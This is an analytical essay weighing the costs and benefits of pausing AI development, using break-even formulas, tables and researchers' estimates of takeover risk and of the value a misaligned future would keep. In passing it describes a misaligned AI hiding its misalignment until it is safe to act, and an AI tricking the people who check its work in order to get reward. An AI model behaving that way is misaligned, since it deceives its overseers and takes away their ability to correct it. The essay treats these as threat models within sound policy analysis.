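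In the earlier example of a pause that cuts takeover risk from 20% to 10%, a 1% chance that the pause becomes permanent barely matters at *v* = 0 but cancels the pause's entire benefit at *v* = 0.9. Barnett's range does not directly give *q*, because most long bans might still end. But at 30%, the middle of his range, *q* would reach 1% if only one in thirty such bans lasted forever.

However, *q* should include only the extra chance of a permanent ban that a pause creates, since governments could also impose a permanent ban in a panic after an AI accident that people survived. If a planned pause with conditions for ending it made such a ban less likely, *q* could be negative. The replies about permitting safe systems matter here because a pause with a workable test for lifting it is less likely to last forever than one that demands proof of safety.

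### Whether later people would still want what we want

Cosmological estimates cover how much matter remains available, not how well people will use it. Barnett pointed out that Bostrom's argument assumes a delay wouldn't affect that, under which people who set out after a million years of waiting would build a civilisation just as valuable by our standards as people who set out this century.

Barnett found this hard to reconcile with the usual fear of misaligned AI. If human values are so fragile that a small error in an AI's goals would ruin the future, then a few thousand years of cultural and biological change might ruin it too. So someone who sets *v* near zero because they think values are fragile should expect a long pause to lose value much faster than one part in 10 billion a year. Someone who doesn't mind our distant descendants having strange values has less reason to insist that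 *v* is zero.

The objection that values will drift during a pause is stronger against a pause of millennia than against one of a few years. Our grandchildren will share our biology and inherit much of our culture, and they can argue with our views before rejecting them. An AI's goals could differ from ours by much more than theirs will. Values also change without a pause, so drift counts as a loss from waiting only if early AI would preserve the values of people alive now, which some people hope for and others fear.

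Later values could also be better. In his paper on cosmology, Ord writes that a civilisation's aims might drift until very different ones replace them, and that it is unclear whether this would generally be good or bad. In his work on long-term trajectories, he notes that if humanity's values become fixed, improving them beforehand could guide people for millions of years. Someone who expects moral progress to continue could subtract its benefits from the annual loss, and might conclude that a modest delay improves the future even before counting any reduction in risk.

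Enforcing a pause could instead damage institutions. Barnett worried that years of surveillance and distrust would do harm that outlasted the rules, and cited the political differences that persist between eastern and western Germany. The harm would depend more on how governments enforced the pause than on how long it lasted.

Others estimate a high annual loss because they care especially about people alive now, so they count deaths during a delay as a direct loss even if new people replace those who die. Barnett, whose case for faster AI rests largely on concern for people alive now, says that outside debates about AI, hardly anyone asks him about effects over billions of years.

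Economists get a similar result when they apply pure time preference, which counts a benefit for less merely because it comes later. Ord gives several reasons not to apply it here. Future money is often worth less because its owners will be richer, but that does not make future happiness worth less. He also cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit, even if they want their own benefits soon. The chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy a later benefit is a sound reason to discount it, but background risk already includes that chance, so discounting for it again would count it twice.

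### A range for the annual loss

At the low end, Christiano estimates that *c* is about 10⁻¹⁰ a year, and Ord's calculation puts it nearer 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Both figures depend on the assumptions that only physical waste matters, so that waiting adds no risk of extinction and later people would use the endowment as well as we would, and that a good life counts equally whenever it happens and whoever lives it. Few people who think carefully about nuclear weapons could accept the assumption about extinction, because it requires a background risk one-hundredth of the lowest guess in the table.

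With background risk included, *c* is probably between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 a year. Where it falls depends mostly on how dangerous nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics are and how much of that danger a pause would prolong.

The high end, about 5 × 10⁻³ or half a percent a year, requires two pessimistic assumptions. One is that background risk is at its ceiling of about 0.2% a year, every catastrophe ends civilisation for good, and delay adds to all of the danger. The other is that changing values and the deaths of people alive now take away another 0.3% a year, or roughly a quarter of the future's value per century. The 0.3% is an unmeasured figure that gives weight to the view that the future is worth less if it belongs to strangers, and someone who holds that view strongly could justify a higher number.

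## How do break-even pause lengths and risk thresholds move?

Bostrom's annual loss of one billionth and the pessimistic figure of half a percent differ by a factor of five million. The retained share, *v*, has a much smaller effect over most of its range. Raising it from 0 to 0.99 shortens the break-even pause a hundredfold, and only values extremely close to 1 shorten it much further.

### One percentage point of risk

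The table gives the break-even pause for a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk, for example from 11% to 10%. It uses the short version of the formula, Δ*p*(1 − *v*)/*c*. When the remaining risk is 10%, the exact break-even pauses are up to 11% longer.

| Annual loss (*c*) | *v* = 0 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0.9 | *v* = 0.99 | *v* = 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 10 million years | 5 million years | 1 million years | 100,000 years | 10 years |
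| One in 10,000 | 100 years | 50 years | 10 years | 1 year | 53 minutes |
| One in 1,000 | 10 years | 5 years | 1 year | 5 weeks | 5 minutes |
| One in 200 | 2 years | 1 year | 10 weeks | 1 week | 1 minute |

A ten-point cut multiplies every entry by ten. The entries at *v* = −1 are twice those at *v* = 0, and no pause breaks even when *v* is 1 or higher.

The top row counts only wasted starlight and matter, so a ten-year pause loses one hundred-millionth of the future's value. A one-percentage-point cut in risk outweighs that loss unless *v* is within about a millionth of 1. Ord's figure for the expanding universe makes that margin five times narrower. No argument about what future AIs will want or feel could establish *v* that precisely. So anyone who counts only physical waste and thinks misaligned futures would be even slightly worse than human-directed ones should accept a ten-year pause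 that cuts risk by one point.

In the other rows, ordinary disagreements about *v* decide the matter. Rearranging the formula gives the retained share at which a pause of T years stops being worthwhile:

v = 1 − cT/Δp

For a ten-year pause that lowers risk by one percentage point, that limit on *v* is 0.9 when the annual loss is one in 10,000. Two people who put *v* at 0.8 and 0.95 would therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pause. At an annual loss of one in 1,000 the limit is 0, so the pause is worthwhile only if misaligned futures are worse than an empty universe. At one in 200 the limit is −4, and hardly anybody would accept the pause, whatever they think of AI.

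### What a ten-year pause has to achieve

Some people do propose a ten-year delay. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments hold back superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Ryan Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) also allows ten years for a plan that depends on strong international cooperation. It allows one to three years if only the US government acts, and two to nine months if a leading company uses up its lead over competitors.

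Solving the formula for the risk reduction gives *c*T/(1 − *v*). The table shows how many percentage points of takeover risk a ten-year pause must remove to break even.

| Annual loss (*c*) | *v* = 0 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0.9 | *v* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 |
| One in 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| One in 200 | 5 | 10 | 50 | Impossible |

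At one in 1,000 and *v* = 0.99, the pause would have to cut the probability of takeover from 100% to zero. The requirement is proportional to the pause's length, so a three-year pause needs three tenths of each figure in the table and a nine-month pause needs about a thirteenth. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred tight limits on computing power, which he thought would often gain 15 to 30 years. At 30 years, the requirement is three times the table's figure.

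Whether a pause could remove that much risk is a matter of judgement, and Lifland is one of the few people who have published numbers. *What Is AI 2040?* (Ryuta Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's summary of the plan, gives his estimate that the ten-year plan would have a 72% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover, against 25% for a race at nearly full speed. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that the slowdown is much better than the race. In the formula, this means the takeover risk falls from 75% to 28%.

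| Retained share (*v*) | Value of going ahead | Value of pausing, before losses | Largest loss worth accepting | The same, per year for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 65% | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.86 | 27% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.925 | 0.972 | 4.8% | 0.48% |
| 0.99 | 0.9925 | 0.9972 | 0.47% | 0.047% |

On these estimates, a ten-year pause is worthwhile up to a retained share of about 0.9, even if each year of the pause loses 0.5%. The limit rises to about 0.98 if the yearly loss is 0.1%, and to 0.998 if it is 0.01%. So a reader who trusts Lifland's numbers can be very unsure about *v* and still know what the formula implies.

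Readers have some reason to distrust these estimates, because Lifland helped to write the plan he is assessing. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project and also co-wrote the plan, gives somewhat different odds. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (July 2026), he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even with the plan, and considers loss of control more likely than not under present conditions. If we read those statements as a fall in risk from 50% to 15%, the half-percent limit on *v* drops from 0.9 to about 0.86. A sceptic might think that the plan would achieve only a tenth of the reduction Lifland expects, taking the risk from 75% to about 70%. The limit would then be about 0.4 at half a percent a year, and about 0.8 at one in 1,000.

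The reduction comes partly from measures other than delay, since the plan also requires companies to publish their research and lets governments inspect one another's data centres. Lifland's estimates for less demanding plans suggest that much of the gain takes very little time. If the leading laboratory only used part of its lead for safety, he would expect a 40% chance of avoiding takeover instead of 25%, and the final run-up to dangerous AI would last about 1.1 years instead of about one. That is a 15-point cut in risk for roughly a month of delay, which is worthwhile at half a percent a year for any *v* below about 0.997.

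The long delay is harder to justify. With domestic regulation and export controls, Lifland estimates a 45% chance and a run-up of about a year and a half. The international plan raises the chance to 72% and lengthens the run-up to about six years, so the extra four and a half years remove 27 points of risk, or six points a year. At *v* = 0.9 and an annual loss of half a percent, each of those years must remove five points to break even. The extra years are therefore close to break-even, unlike the first month.

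### When to stop waiting

Once a pause has begun, extending it by a year loses about *c* and gains 1 − *v* times the fall in takeover risk that year. Extending it is therefore worthwhile as long as the risk is still falling by more than *c*/(1 − *v*) a year, which is a tenth of the figure in the ten-year table.

Greenblatt, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, had suggested much the same rule to Barnett (2023), in *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, a discussion on the EA Forum. He thought that people who care mainly about the far future should want to pause until the yearly fall in AI risk drops to about the yearly risk of disaster from everything else. He guessed that this threshold was between 0.01 and 0.1 percentage points a year. The other disasters he counted included ones that people survive, such as a nuclear war that leaves a broken society to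 build AI much less carefully. He thought that if countries cooperated well enough to reduce those dangers too, the threshold might be much lower and the pause longer.

In the same discussion, Greenblatt guessed that AIs that took over would achieve 10 to 30% of the value people would. Together, his estimates imply an annual loss of between one in 14,000 and one in 1,100, within the range that background risk makes plausible. Someone who accepted that annual loss but put *v* at 0.9 would end the pause much sooner, when the risk was still falling by 0.07 to 0.9 percentage points a year.

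The rule limits how quickly the risk may still be falling when the pause ends. The remaining risk can be much larger than the reduction in the pause's last year, and Greenblatt expected it to be perhaps more than ten times as large.

An invented example shows how the retained share, *v*, affects the best pause length. Suppose the takeover risk starts at 20% and halves with every five years of pause, and each year of delay loses 0.1% of the future's value. If misaligned futures are worthless, the best pause lasts about 24 years. It lasts 19 years at *v* = 0.5 and seven at *v* = 0.9. At *v* = 0.99 the pause isn't worth starting, because even the first year cuts the risk by less than three percentage points, and it would have to cut it by ten to make up for the delay.

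The break-even pause changes much more, from about 200 years at *v* = 0 to less than 20 at *v* = 0.9. In this example, each time 1 − *v* halves, the break-even length roughly halves, while the best length falls by only five years because the risk halves every five years. People who disagree about *v* may therefore disagree less about what to do next year than their break-even figures suggest. But the example applies only if safety research makes quick progress at the start of a pause. Kokotajlo thinks human researchers working alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment, and he puts his hopes in large numbers of trustworthy AI researchers becoming available partway through the pause.

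### Barnett's four outcomes

In the 2023 discussion, Barnett and Greenblatt argued about how much it would matter if AIs took over. Greenblatt suspected they might have only "minor quantitative disagreements" and asked for numbers. Barnett replied on 24 December with values for four outcomes, adding that he hadn't thought much about the exact figures.

| | Built tomorrow | Built in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
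| Aligned AI | 100% | 50% |
| Unaligned AI | 15% | 25% |

The left-hand column sets the retained share, *v*, at 0.15, which is within Greenblatt's range of 0.1 to 0.3. So the two men agreed about *v* but still disagreed about how long to wait.

Suppose a 100-year pause removed all risk of AI takeover. On Barnett's scale, pausing would be worth 0.5 and going ahead would be worth 1 − 0.85*p*, where *p* is the present risk of takeover. Pausing is better only if that risk is above 59%. Greenblatt put it at perhaps 25%, which would make going ahead worth 0.79, so by Barnett's values even this pause would be worse than going ahead.

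His view that a takeover wouldn't ruin everything explains very little of his high tolerance for risk. If unaligned AI were worth nothing, the threshold would still be 50%. At *v* = 0.5 it would be 100%, so a 100-year delay would only just break even against a certain takeover. The next table shows the largest present risk at which going ahead is at least as good as a 100-year delay that removes all the risk.

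| Value lost over 100 years | *v* = 0 | *v* = 0.15 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Barnett) | 50% | 59% | 100% | Any risk |
| 10% (one in 1,000 a year) | 10% | 12% | 20% | 100% |
| 1% (one in 10,000 a year) | 1% | 1.2% | 2% | 10% |
| 0.00001% (one in a billion a year) | 0.00001% | 0.000012% | 0.00002% | 0.0001% |

If misaligned futures keep none of their value, rather than the 0.15 share Barnett uses, the risk threshold falls by nine percentage points. Keeping his 0.15 share but replacing his annual loss with one in 1,000 lowers the threshold by 47 points. Greenblatt's stopping rule, applied over a century, gives a threshold between 1% and 10%.

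Another participant, posting as frib, questioned the 50%, thinking that a simple calculation would put aligned AI in a hundred years very close to 100%. Frib asked whether Barnett was counting the chance of extinction before 2123. Barnett replied, without mentioning extinction, that he cares less about humanity as a species than about the people who exist now, their communities and relationships, their present values, and the existence of thinking beings with good lives. He wrote that much of that would be gone in a hundred years.

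The figure therefore reflects what he values, so a discovery about nuclear weapons or pandemics wouldn't change it. Evidence about how AIs behave wouldn't change it either, since it concerns only what happens when AI turns out well. If the loss is spread evenly, it comes to half a percent a year, which is the top of the range for *c* before adding any background risk.

Short pauses can be worthwhile on his numbers. At a loss of half a percent a year and *v* = 0.15, a ten-year pause breaks even if it removes about six points of risk, and a one-point reduction justifies a pause of about 20 months. The loss might be slightly faster at first. Barnett has since estimated that nearly a billion of the eight billion people now alive would die in the first decade, and if the loss followed those deaths, that decade would lose about 6% instead of 5%. These results fit his later judgements about one-year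 and ten-year delays.

One entry in Barnett's table doesn't fit the formula, which assumes that delay shrinks good and bad futures by the same fraction. On his numbers, unaligned AI is worth more in a hundred years (25%) than tomorrow (15%). He doesn't explain why. Perhaps a takeover a century from now would spare everyone alive today, whereas one tomorrow might kill them. As a result, *v* rises from 0.15 to 0.5 over the century. If the present risk is above 83%, a 100-year delay is then worthwhile even if it doesn't lower the risk at all, because the probable disaster would happen to other people. Someone who gives special weight to people alive now may well accept that, but to anyone else the entry looks like a mistake in a quick guess.

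### Pauses that never end or that backfire

The largest loss worth accepting also limits how high a chance of a permanent pause is acceptable. If permanence were the only way a pause could lose value, the highest acceptable chance would be about Δ*p*(1 − *v*). For a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk, that is 1% if misaligned futures are worthless, 0.5% if they keep half the value, and 0.1% if they keep 90%. Few people would claim to know that an international ban on AI had less than a 0.1% chance of lasting forever.

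On Lifland's estimates, the tolerable chance is higher, at 65% for *v* = 0 and 4.8% for *v* = 0.9, before counting yearly losses. With *v* = 0.9 and an annual loss of 0.1%, a ten-year delay lowers it to about 3.9%. With an annual loss of 0.5%, the same delay lowers it to zero.

This calculation assumes that a permanent pause forfeits the future that people would otherwise have had. It forfeits less if alignment can't be solved. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI Futures Project's plan lets the pause continue indefinitely if alignment stays unsolved. Suppose there is a 5% chance that nobody ever solves it. Going ahead would then have led to a takeover, so a permanent pause gives up only a misaligned future worth *v*, and the expected loss is 5% of *v*. At *v* = 0 the expected loss is zero. At *v* = 0.9 it is 4.5% of the value of a human-directed future, which almost cancels the 4.7% that the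 plan would gain on Lifland's numbers. People who place a high value on AI civilisations therefore have more to lose from a treaty that waits for proof of safety, even if alignment has no solution.

A pause can also raise the risk. Kokotajlo worries most that a deal will collapse. A race that restarted several years later might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and would go faster than the one the deal interrupted. His group proposes arranging in advance to destroy data centres built after the agreement if the agreement fails. Greenblatt's example of a nuclear war followed by careless AI development is another way the risk could rise, since the damage comes from a higher *p*′.

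The factor (1 − *v*) applies to these harms just as it does to the benefits. A pause that raised takeover risk by five points would lose 5% of the future's value at *v* = 0 and 0.5% at *v* = 0.9. Suppose a pause has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by ten points and a 40% chance of collapsing and raising it by ten. It cuts the risk by two points on average, whatever the value of *v*, but *v* changes how much delay is acceptable in return. If each year of delay loses one-thousandth of the future's value, the break-even delay is about 20 years at *v* = 0 and two years at *v* = 0.9. A pause that raises the risk on average is harmful at any *v* below 1.

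Barnett doubts that Δ*p* is much above zero. He argues that aeroplanes, cars, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, and that a pause would mostly interrupt this process for AI. He adds that recent models have become better at doing what users want and that he sees no evidence that their good behaviour is an act. Kokotajlo replies that a capable misaligned system might notice its misalignment and hide it until it no longer needed to, so the worst failures wouldn't show up in use until it was too late to fix them. If Barnett is right about Δ*p*, the break-even pause is close to zero in every column of the first table, including *v* = 0.

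## How much value would a misaligned future keep?

The break-even tables treat the retained share, *v*, as a known number, but few people have tried to estimate it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes a common view among people who expect superintelligence. On this view, outcomes are effectively all or nothing and depend on whether developers solve alignment, so *v* is zero. The people who give a number have mostly done so in passing, in online comments, and they weren't all estimating the same thing.

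### Published estimates

Greenblatt gives the clearest estimate. He thinks AIs that had taken power would get 10 to 30% as much value from the cosmic endowment as people would, judged by the preferences he thinks he would hold after a great deal of reflection. By the same standard, he would expect an alien civilisation to achieve 50 to 90% of the value of a human one. He has little confidence in these moral judgements.

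Barnett's 15%, from the same discussion, compares unaligned AI built tomorrow with aligned AI built tomorrow. Because he cares especially about people alive now, part of the missing 85% may be harm to them rather than a worse civilisation afterwards. In a later essay he set that concern aside and asked what a total utilitarian, who wants to maximise total welfare regardless of who enjoys it, should think. He judged alignment work "plausibly approximately neutral" on that view, which implies a *v* of about 1, though it could be well above or below that.

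Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger are much more pessimistic in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future* (2022). The views are mainly those of Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time. He thinks fully aligned superintelligence would almost certainly bring about a utopia, and that the AI people are likely to build by default would leave a "valueless wasteland". He sorts possible futures into seven bins, from "strong utopia", which achieves at least 95% of the future's potential value, to "strong dystopia", in which something actively works against everything people care about. Two "meh" bins lie between them, one with conscious experience and one without. He gives strong dystopia less than half a percent in every scenario he considers.

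Only the top bin is defined as a share of value, so averaging over the bins doesn't give the share retained. Soares's ranking of futures is more useful here. He puts a future guided by aligned superintelligence first, followed by one run by people who never build superintelligence, one run by a randomly chosen alien species, and one run by misaligned AI. His vague intuition is that value drops by a big factor at each step. If each drop is at least tenfold, *v* is at most one in a thousand.

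| Estimate | Compared with | Retained share (*v*) |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Bensinger | Fully aligned superintelligence | 0.001 or less (implied) |
| Greenblatt | People in control of the endowment | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Barnett, by his own values | Aligned AI built tomorrow | 0.15 |
| Barnett, as a total utilitarian | AI that shares human preferences | Around 1, very uncertain |

The first three rows lead to similar decisions. For a one-percentage-point cut in takeover risk and an annual loss of one in 1,000, the break-even pause is about ten years on Soares's view and seven to nine years on Greenblatt's. On the last row it is roughly zero. The decision therefore depends much more on whether misaligned futures keep nearly all of the value than on whether they keep a thousandth or a fifth of it.

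### Which AIs the estimates cover

Greenblatt's figure applies only to AIs that take over. He thinks this condition lowers *v*, because developers will presumably try to build AIs that don't seize power, so a takeover would show that they had failed to instil the values they wanted.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett thinks it more likely that no single AI will ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expects unaligned AIs to campaign for legal rights, get jobs and trade their labour for property, which could leave people better off.

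A commenter on Soares and Bensinger's essay defines misalignment more narrowly, and would call an AI aligned by default if it turned out to do what people want without anyone steering it there. This definition moves the best accidental outcomes out of the misaligned category, which lowers both *v* and the takeover probability *p*.

A cost-benefit estimate can use any of these definitions, provided *p* and *v* use the same one. Suppose AIs with unintended goals have a 20% chance of ending up in charge. In half of those cases they take charge peacefully and keep 90% of the value, and in the other half they seize power and keep 10%. Counting both groups gives *p* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.5, for an expected loss of 0.10. Counting only the cases where they seize power gives *p* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.1, for a loss of 0.09. These results are close, but mixing the definitions would give a loss of 0.18 with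 *p* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.1, or 0.05 with *p* = 0.1 and *v* = 0.5.

### Value on purpose and value by accident

Greenblatt and Barnett argued about *v* again in the comments on Barnett's utilitarian essay. Much of their disagreement was about how a civilisation would use its resources.

Barnett expects that if developers solve alignment, people will mostly spend the resulting wealth on their own consumption. AIs would do the work, and whether those AIs were conscious would depend mainly on whether conscious workers were more efficient. Unaligned AIs would have similar reasons to use efficient workers, so Barnett sees no reason to expect less consciousness in a civilisation they controlled.

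Greenblatt instead expects the vast majority of the value to come from beings who set out to create it, because deliberate effort is so much more effective than luck. A computer designed to hold as many good lives as possible could contain far more value than one running a factory whose workers happen to feel something. Christiano made a similar point in 2018. He thought that if an AI wanted to fill the universe with some object, and the objects turned out to have good experiences, the total value would probably still be too small to matter, since nobody would be trying to make those experiences good.

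Barnett answered that consumption includes happiness. An AI that gives itself intense pleasure for selfish reasons adds as much welfare as one that gives the same pleasure to somebody else, and a utilitarian has no reason to care about the motive. Greenblatt replied that the motive affects how much happiness is produced. Ten billion people who want only their own happiness will produce ten billion happy lives, which would use a negligible share of the endowment. He also suspected that present training methods would give AIs preferences about what happens in the world rather than about their own experiences.

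A simple model shows how much depends on this. Suppose people would spend a fraction *h* of the endowment on creating value deliberately, and all other activity yields a fraction *i* as much value for the same resources. If misaligned AIs never create value deliberately, then:

v = i / (h + (1 − h)i)

| Value of ordinary activity (*i*) | People spend 50% on purpose | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
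| One hundredth | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| One thousandth | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

These inputs are invented, but the pattern helps explain how the two men can disagree so much. The share depends on two beliefs that aren't mainly about AI: that people will use a large part of the endowment well, and that accidental value is sparse. Someone who holds both beliefs gets a share near zero, and someone who doubts both gets a share near one.

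Greenblatt gave several reasons to expect a high *h*. People will have a very long time to reflect, and much smarter advisers to help them. The richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they describe as altruism. He also expects those who never reflect to compete for things that take little computing power, such as land on Earth or the most attractive stars. If people who wanted vast amounts of computation for moral purposes held 10% of wealth, they could buy most of the computing power cheaply from everyone else.

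Barnett doubts that human preferences point in this direction. Few people are total utilitarians. Apart from wanting children, which is becoming less common, people seldom express a strong wish to add conscious beings to the world. He thinks the most common reason people create them is to use them for something else, as when farmers breed animals for meat. Most people would rather preserve wild habitats than intervene to reduce wild animals' suffering. They would also object to turning protected land into data centres full of happy AIs, which a total utilitarian might welcome.

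He adds that population size matters. Aligned AI might make a small number of people extremely rich, whereas unaligned AIs might form a far larger population with lower incomes. Since extra income adds less and less to welfare, the larger population could have more total welfare. If welfare grew with the square root of income, for example, a population 10,000 times as large would get 100 times the total welfare from the same resources, and *v* would be 100. Greenblatt thought both populations would be negligible compared with the computation spent on deliberately creating value, and he wasn't convinced that the unaligned case would have more AIs.

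Even AIs that cared about welfare might not create much of it by human standards. Two civilisations could both want to fill the universe with good experiences but disagree about which experiences are best. Greenblatt thinks one could easily get a hundredth of the value from each unit of computation, as judged by the other. If AIs used the entire endowment to create such experiences and people would have used only half of it, *v* would be about 0.02.

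### Redrawing values at random

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, used a toy model to explain why he would expect people to serve utilitarian values better than unaligned AIs would. The model assumes a million value systems that fit human moral concepts, including Shah's own. People actually hold only some of these, say a thousand, including his. An aligned AI gives each of those thousand equal weight, so Shah's gets one thousandth.

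An unaligned AI holds some number *S* of value systems, chosen at random from the million. The chance that Shah's is among them is *S* in a million. If it is, it shares the AI's attention with the others and gets a weight of 1/*S*. The expected weight is therefore:

(S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000

The number of value systems the AI holds cancels out. By Shah's values, the unaligned AI is worth a thousandth as much as the aligned one. The same reasoning applies to utilitarianism or any other value system, as long as some people already hold it and an AI would have to arrive at it by luck.

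AIs may not get their values at random, because they learn from what people write. Suppose an unaligned AI draws a fraction *w* of its values from the thousand human values and the rest at random from the million possible ones. Then *v* is *w* + (1 − *w*)/1,000, or very nearly *w*. So an AI that inherited a fifth of its values from people would keep about a fifth of the value. The toy model gives a strong reason to expect AIs whose values are unrelated to ours to keep little value, but we can't use it to estimate how much of our values AIs would inherit.

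Barnett raised his point about drifting values here too, adding that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago. Shah agreed that it would be bad if our descendants valued war and slavery, but he still expected to have more in common with future people than with unaligned AIs.

Their deeper disagreement was over whether utilitarian values are as rare as the model assumes. Here *v* is how common a value is among AIs divided by how common it is among people. Barnett argued that utilitarian values are already uncommon among people, so AIs could easily match us. He compared them to an interest in building pyramids. People aren't obsessed with pyramids, so he saw no reason to think other intelligent beings would be less interested in them than we are. "Create lots of good experiences" is likewise a simple idea that many kinds of mind might reach.

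Shah replied that people become utilitarians not only because the idea is simple but also because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy. He sees no particular reason to expect empathy in an unaligned AI, and a mind that formed differently is less likely to meet a long list of conditions. Barnett thought that empathy, in the sense of sharing others' feelings, might not matter much, because explicit utilitarianism seems, anecdotally, to be more common among autistic people, whom he described as having less of that kind of empathy. Shah objected to extrapolating from differences among humans to minds that differ from all of them.

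Shah's reasoning seems a better guide to the average case than Barnett's. Most of Barnett's arguments show only that AIs could be more utilitarian than people, not that they probably would be. Shah accepted that, for a total utilitarian, the value of alignment work is very uncertain and might be negative, but he objected to treating that uncertainty as a reason not to slow AI down.

### What training leaves behind

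Barnett thinks it strange to prefer aliens to AIs. Aliens would have no connection to human culture, while AIs learn from an enormous amount of human writing and have developers who care about making them behave well. He expects even an unaligned AI to share people's general concepts of what is valuable, though perhaps not their exact preferences. He sees little reason to expect its preferences to be as arbitrary as a wish for paperclips.

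Greenblatt prefers aliens partly out of a kind of fairness. Aliens would be in a position much like ours, so he thinks we should be fairly content to swap places with them. He also gives less weight to those of his values that look like accidents of human evolution. These intuitions apply less well to AI. As for AI's training on human data, he describes a process slightly worse than the one he expects. An AI spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting the next word in low-quality web text. Its developers then reward it for results, and often the best way to get the reward is to trick the people checking its work. The resulting AI would know a great deal about human values but might be pursuing something else.

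Soares expects more overlap in values between species that evolved than between people and AI. He suggests that human kindness depended on a particular mix of circumstances: our ancestors relied on people outside their families, they weren't clever enough to calculate the advantage of every favour, and evolution didn't have time to narrow their sympathies again. Some aliens might have gone through something similar, but he doesn't think a large overlap with misaligned AI is plausible.

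However, overlap doesn't always raise *v*. Soares notes that beings that care about some of the same things as we do are more likely to produce both the best and the worst outcomes. An AI with no interest in minds would have no reason to torture them, though it might make them suffer as a side effect. An AI that learned about suffering from people and came to want it could produce a future much worse than an empty universe.

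### Whether anyone would be there to enjoy it

On many moral views, a future without conscious beings is worth nothing, even if it has sophisticated machines. Barnett thinks consciousness probably arises in any sufficiently complex mind. Humans and octopuses both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. They share almost no brain structures, so consciousness may have evolved at least twice. Leading theories also tend to explain consciousness by how a system processes information, and a computer could do that processing too. According to global workspace theory, for instance, a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

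He adds that a being's life can have value even if its goal is arbitrary. People get satisfaction from owning an expensive watch, and a conscious AI might enjoy making paperclips just as much. Some utilitarians count satisfied preferences rather than feelings, and on their view the AI's life might have value without the AI being conscious.

Soares thinks consciousness is more of an accident. He imagines a time machine that tries out random sequences of actions and resets the universe whenever the result isn't full of paperclips. It would steer the world towards paperclips very powerfully, and would appear to outwit anyone who interfered, without thinking or feeling anything. Powerful goal-seeking therefore doesn't require consciousness, at least in principle. If his understanding has no huge mistakes in it, he puts the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient at between one to two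 and one to three. He gives about a one-in-four chance that it does have such a mistake.

Soares also warns against trusting our sympathy for things that behave as we do, since people readily see minds in cartoons and natural phenomena. In his hypothetical example, what matters morally is silently telling yourself "I sneezed" after a sneeze. A dog sneezes for the same evolutionary reasons as we do, but that wouldn't show that it tells itself anything afterwards. Similarly, the octopus's behaviour may come from the same pressures as ours without the same experience behind it.

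Shah suggested that pain and pleasure may serve no function in current AI systems because of how these systems learn. In animals, pain and pleasure help the brain learn while it is acting. An AI system does most of its learning during training, when an algorithm compares its output with a target and adjusts its internal numbers. The system never receives the resulting score as an input. Shah gave roughly a 20% chance, which he called a made-up number, that something along these lines explains why animals have feelings and AIs might not.

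Neither side has a theory that settles whether misaligned AIs would be conscious, and *v* is limited by the chance that they would be. If only conscious beings count and that chance is 50%, *v* can reach 0.5 only if the AIs do as well as people whenever they are conscious. Barnett replies that AIs might be more conscious than people or have more welfare per unit of energy, which would remove that limit. Nobody knows how to measure either.

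### The company and the simulated civilisation

In a 2018 essay, Christiano took a position between these camps. He distinguished two questions that people often treat as one, whether an AI is aligned and whether it is a good successor. An aligned AI, in his sense, tries to do what its operator wants. A good successor is an AI we would be content to hand the world over to, whether or not it serves us. He guessed that the question of which AIs are good successors might be the most important in moral philosophy, because hardly anyone had studied it and we might need the answer soon.

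Christiano noticed that many people feel we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do, as parents are happy for their children. He thought it equally accurate to compare AIs with the companies we create. Someone who imagines automated children filling the universe with a strange machine version of art should also imagine an automated PepsiCo filling it with a strange machine version of profit, which might be valuable in itself but isn't obviously so. He thought neither comparison was remotely accurate. His point was that optimists rely heavily on the comparison with children without any evidence for it.

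Barnett accepts that an automated company might have odd goals, but says it could still be conscious and take satisfaction in meeting them. Christiano answers with his argument about accidental value, that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences because its preferences determine what happens to everything else.

He did describe an unaligned AI that he would favour, though he called the method of building it implausible. Developers would simulate the Earth and let evolution run, restarting as necessary, until it produced intelligent beings with a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They would then show these beings the real world and hand over control. The beings would run on computers at perhaps a thousand times human speed, and ecological disaster couldn't destroy them. They would also find alignment easier than we do, because any AI they built wouldn't think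 much faster than they did.

Christiano trusted them because of a version of the golden rule. If we were the simulated civilisation, we would want our creators to let us out. To guard against a cruel species, people could first test whether the simulated beings would make the same offer to somebody else, and release them only if they would. He was also attracted to an indirect benefit. If civilisations elsewhere reason the same way, some of them might hand their worlds to beings who share our values.

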